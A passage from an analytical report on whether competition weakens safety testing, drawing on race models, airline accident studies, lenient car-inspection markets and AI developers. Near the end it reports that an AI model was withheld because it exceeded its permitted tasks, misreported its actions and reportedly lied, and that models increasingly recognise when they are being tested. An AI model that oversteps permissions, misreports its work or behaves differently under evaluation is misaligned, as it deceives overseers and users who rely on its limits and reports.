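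Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at an *m* of 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of races.

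Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but they chose their examples to illustrate the theory, so the examples hardly test it.

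Even in these models, rivalry does not always lead to haste. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile.

### Why a local utility is different

A water company usually has no rival in its area, so its enmity in the model is close to zero, and the equation then gives complete safety. There is also no single prize for finishing first, since the company can install the same software two years later and get most of the benefit.

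Liability can also make teams safer. Suppose that, in the two-team example, whoever causes a disaster must also pay a penalty as large as the prize. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such a penalty, but their method still works. If a team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 of the prize. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has a 1 percent chance of losing the prize and paying the penalty, an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01. The team gains nothing by cutting safety, so complete safety becomes an equilibrium and the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to zero. This works only if the firm could pay the penalty. A company near bankruptcy has little left to lose, and the law limits what reactor owners would owe.

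A regulator can also set a minimum level of safety and refuse permission to any team below it. To do this, the regulator must be able to tell how safe the system is, and the FAA did not have complete information about MCAS.

For these reasons, the race models describe most utilities poorly, though they fit the companies that sell software to them better. Even for those companies, the models assume that every team knows how much risk it is taking, so they leave out mistakes like those of Boeing and Knight Capital, which did not appreciate the danger they were in.

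### Airline profits and accidents

Aviation offers a better test because its safety record includes many years of uneventful flights. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether an airline had more accidents after a year of poor profits. She counted an event as an accident if it killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the plane.

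Rose used a Poisson model, which suits rare events. It treats the expected number of accidents as the number of departures multiplied by an accident rate, and estimates how that rate varies with the airline's circumstances. She allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan operations, and industry-wide changes in a given year. She measured profitability by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit.

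A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the 1980s, that is the difference between 3.42 and 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But the link was stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, so it is unlikely to exist simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety.

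The effect seemed to come mainly from smaller airlines. Profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, although the accident data were too sparse to establish that the groups differed. Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents. She suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving smaller ones more freedom to vary what they spend on safety.

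Competition can cause low profit, but the two are different. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterward. This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not prove that competition was harmless, because the FAA continued to regulate safety throughout and aircraft were improving.

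Later research found a more complicated link with profits. Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, as described by Brigham Young University (BYU), found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent that profits were above or below the target. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. But managers have more reason to put off expenses when they are just short of a target than when they are going to miss it badly.

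The economist Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though passengers care a great deal about crashes. He concludes that market failures leave mainstream airlines similarly safe, although in theory some should offer more safety than others.

### Inspectors who compete to be lenient

The damage from competition was much clearer among businesses that test cars. In New York State, private garages do the legally required emissions inspections. The state fixes the fee, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing more cars.

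Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million car inspections at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for each car's model, age and mileage, as well as the neighborhood. Each additional rival was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase amounts to about one fewer failure in every 100.

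Areas with many garages might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that leniency was the cause:

- Stations that inspected only their own organization's vehicles, and had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other stations were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars built before the 2001 model year, whose computer checks were easier to manipulate, but not in newer ones.
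- New stations, which needed customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

A garage that failed a car risked losing the owner's repair business, and repairs brought in far more money than inspections. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the next year.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare stations before and after a new competitor arrived. The overall pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so stations rejected only about half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where the new firm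 ended a monopoly, and it began about six months before that firm opened.

Barahona and colleagues think the effect in New York was small because most stations there already had plenty of competition, so one more competitor made little difference. They also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection firms. They recommend letting firms bid for the right to be an area's only inspector, so that they compete before inspections begin.

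Competition pushes a business toward what its customers want, which explains the apparent conflict between the airline and inspection studies. Airline passengers want a safe plane, even if they can't easily judge its safety, while car owners want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the exhaust. Competition therefore weakens a test if the customer who pays for it would rather not know the result.

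The Chilean data contain a further hint of this. After a competitor arrived, air pollution measured nearby rose by about 20 percent, which seems a lot for a change in car inspections. But Barahona and colleagues detected no increase in road accidents, although stations had also become more lenient about brakes and other safety faults. A brake failure could hurt the driver, and they suggest that drivers may still learn about such a fault and repair it later, or drive more carefully until they do.

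Who chooses the tester therefore matters for critical infrastructure. A utility that expects to suffer from bad software has a reason to hire a strict tester, but a manufacturer that needs a certificate before it can sell has a reason to look for a lenient one, especially if the harm would affect other grid users.

### AI developers

AI companies fit the race models better than utilities do. Several are trying to build the most capable system, some compare themselves with rivals on public tests, and a short lead can bring a lot of business. But AI companies have no long record of accidents, so the evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence about airlines.

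*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and press reports. It concludes that all four had visible teams and rules for responsible AI, but that these had limited power to change decisions when there was pressure to release a product. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI. Frimpong found fewer signs of conflict at Microsoft.

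Frimpong chose these companies partly because they faced strong competition and had already had public controversies. He had no companies with little competition, or without controversy, to compare them with, so he could not tell whether competition was the cause. He also worked alone and interviewed nobody. The study is useful for describing how a safety team might lose influence, for instance if it can advise on a release but not stop it. It cannot show how often this happens, or that any particular test was skipped.

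*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest. On average, they saw a 16.6 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That fell to 7 percent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

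Saeri and colleagues say these numbers summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey also defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, so the experts were estimating how bad the results of such a race would be. Their answers are not evidence that competition reduces testing. The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent is perhaps more informative, since it suggests the experts think ordinary precautions would be unusually effective against the problem.

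In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A simple race model would not predict this decision. The company had expected to put Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

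OpenAI had strong rivals and a nearly finished product, yet it accepted a delay because of a test, which is a counterexample to the claim that competition always outweighs safety testing. But the delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it appears. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its computers does not want one that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions. OpenAI might have been less willing to wait over a fault that would harm only people other than its customers.

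A single decision also cannot show how many doubtful models companies have released. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests, and the public learned of this case because the company confirmed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, but most risk management remained voluntary. It also says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize when they are being tested. A company could therefore resist the pressure to hurry and still miss a dangerous fault.

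### When to expect less testing

The models and statistics suggest that the number of rivals matters less than what a company gains by being early and who bears the losses when it is wrong.

| Circumstance | Competition likely to reduce testing | Competition unlikely to reduce testing, or may increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed | A small lead wins most of the business | A later product still sells, or the firm has no rival in its area |
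| Visibility of faults | Faults stay hidden until long after the sale | Faults soon cost the seller money |
| Who is harmed | Mostly people outside the sale | The customer, who can tell good products from bad |
| Who chooses the tester | The company that needs to pass | Someone who would suffer from a wrong result |
| Finances | The firm is short of money or just below a target | The firm can afford a delay and would have to pay for a disaster |
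| Approval | Voluntary, or by someone who cannot see the tests | By a regulator that can see the tests and refuse |

The evidence for these conditions varies in strength. The row on who chooses the tester has the best support, from two large studies with careful comparisons. Rose's and Madsen's results support the row on finances, though they differ on whether the least profitable airlines are the most dangerous. The evidence for the effect of rewarding speed comes mainly from the race models, which nobody has tested against a large set of real technology projects.

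The conditions can also differ from one kind of fault to another within the same company. A maker of grid equipment may test thoroughly for breakdowns because they would quickly lose it money, but neglect faults like those at Odessa, which cost the plants' owners very little. More competition could then improve its testing for breakdowns and weaken its testing for the other faults.
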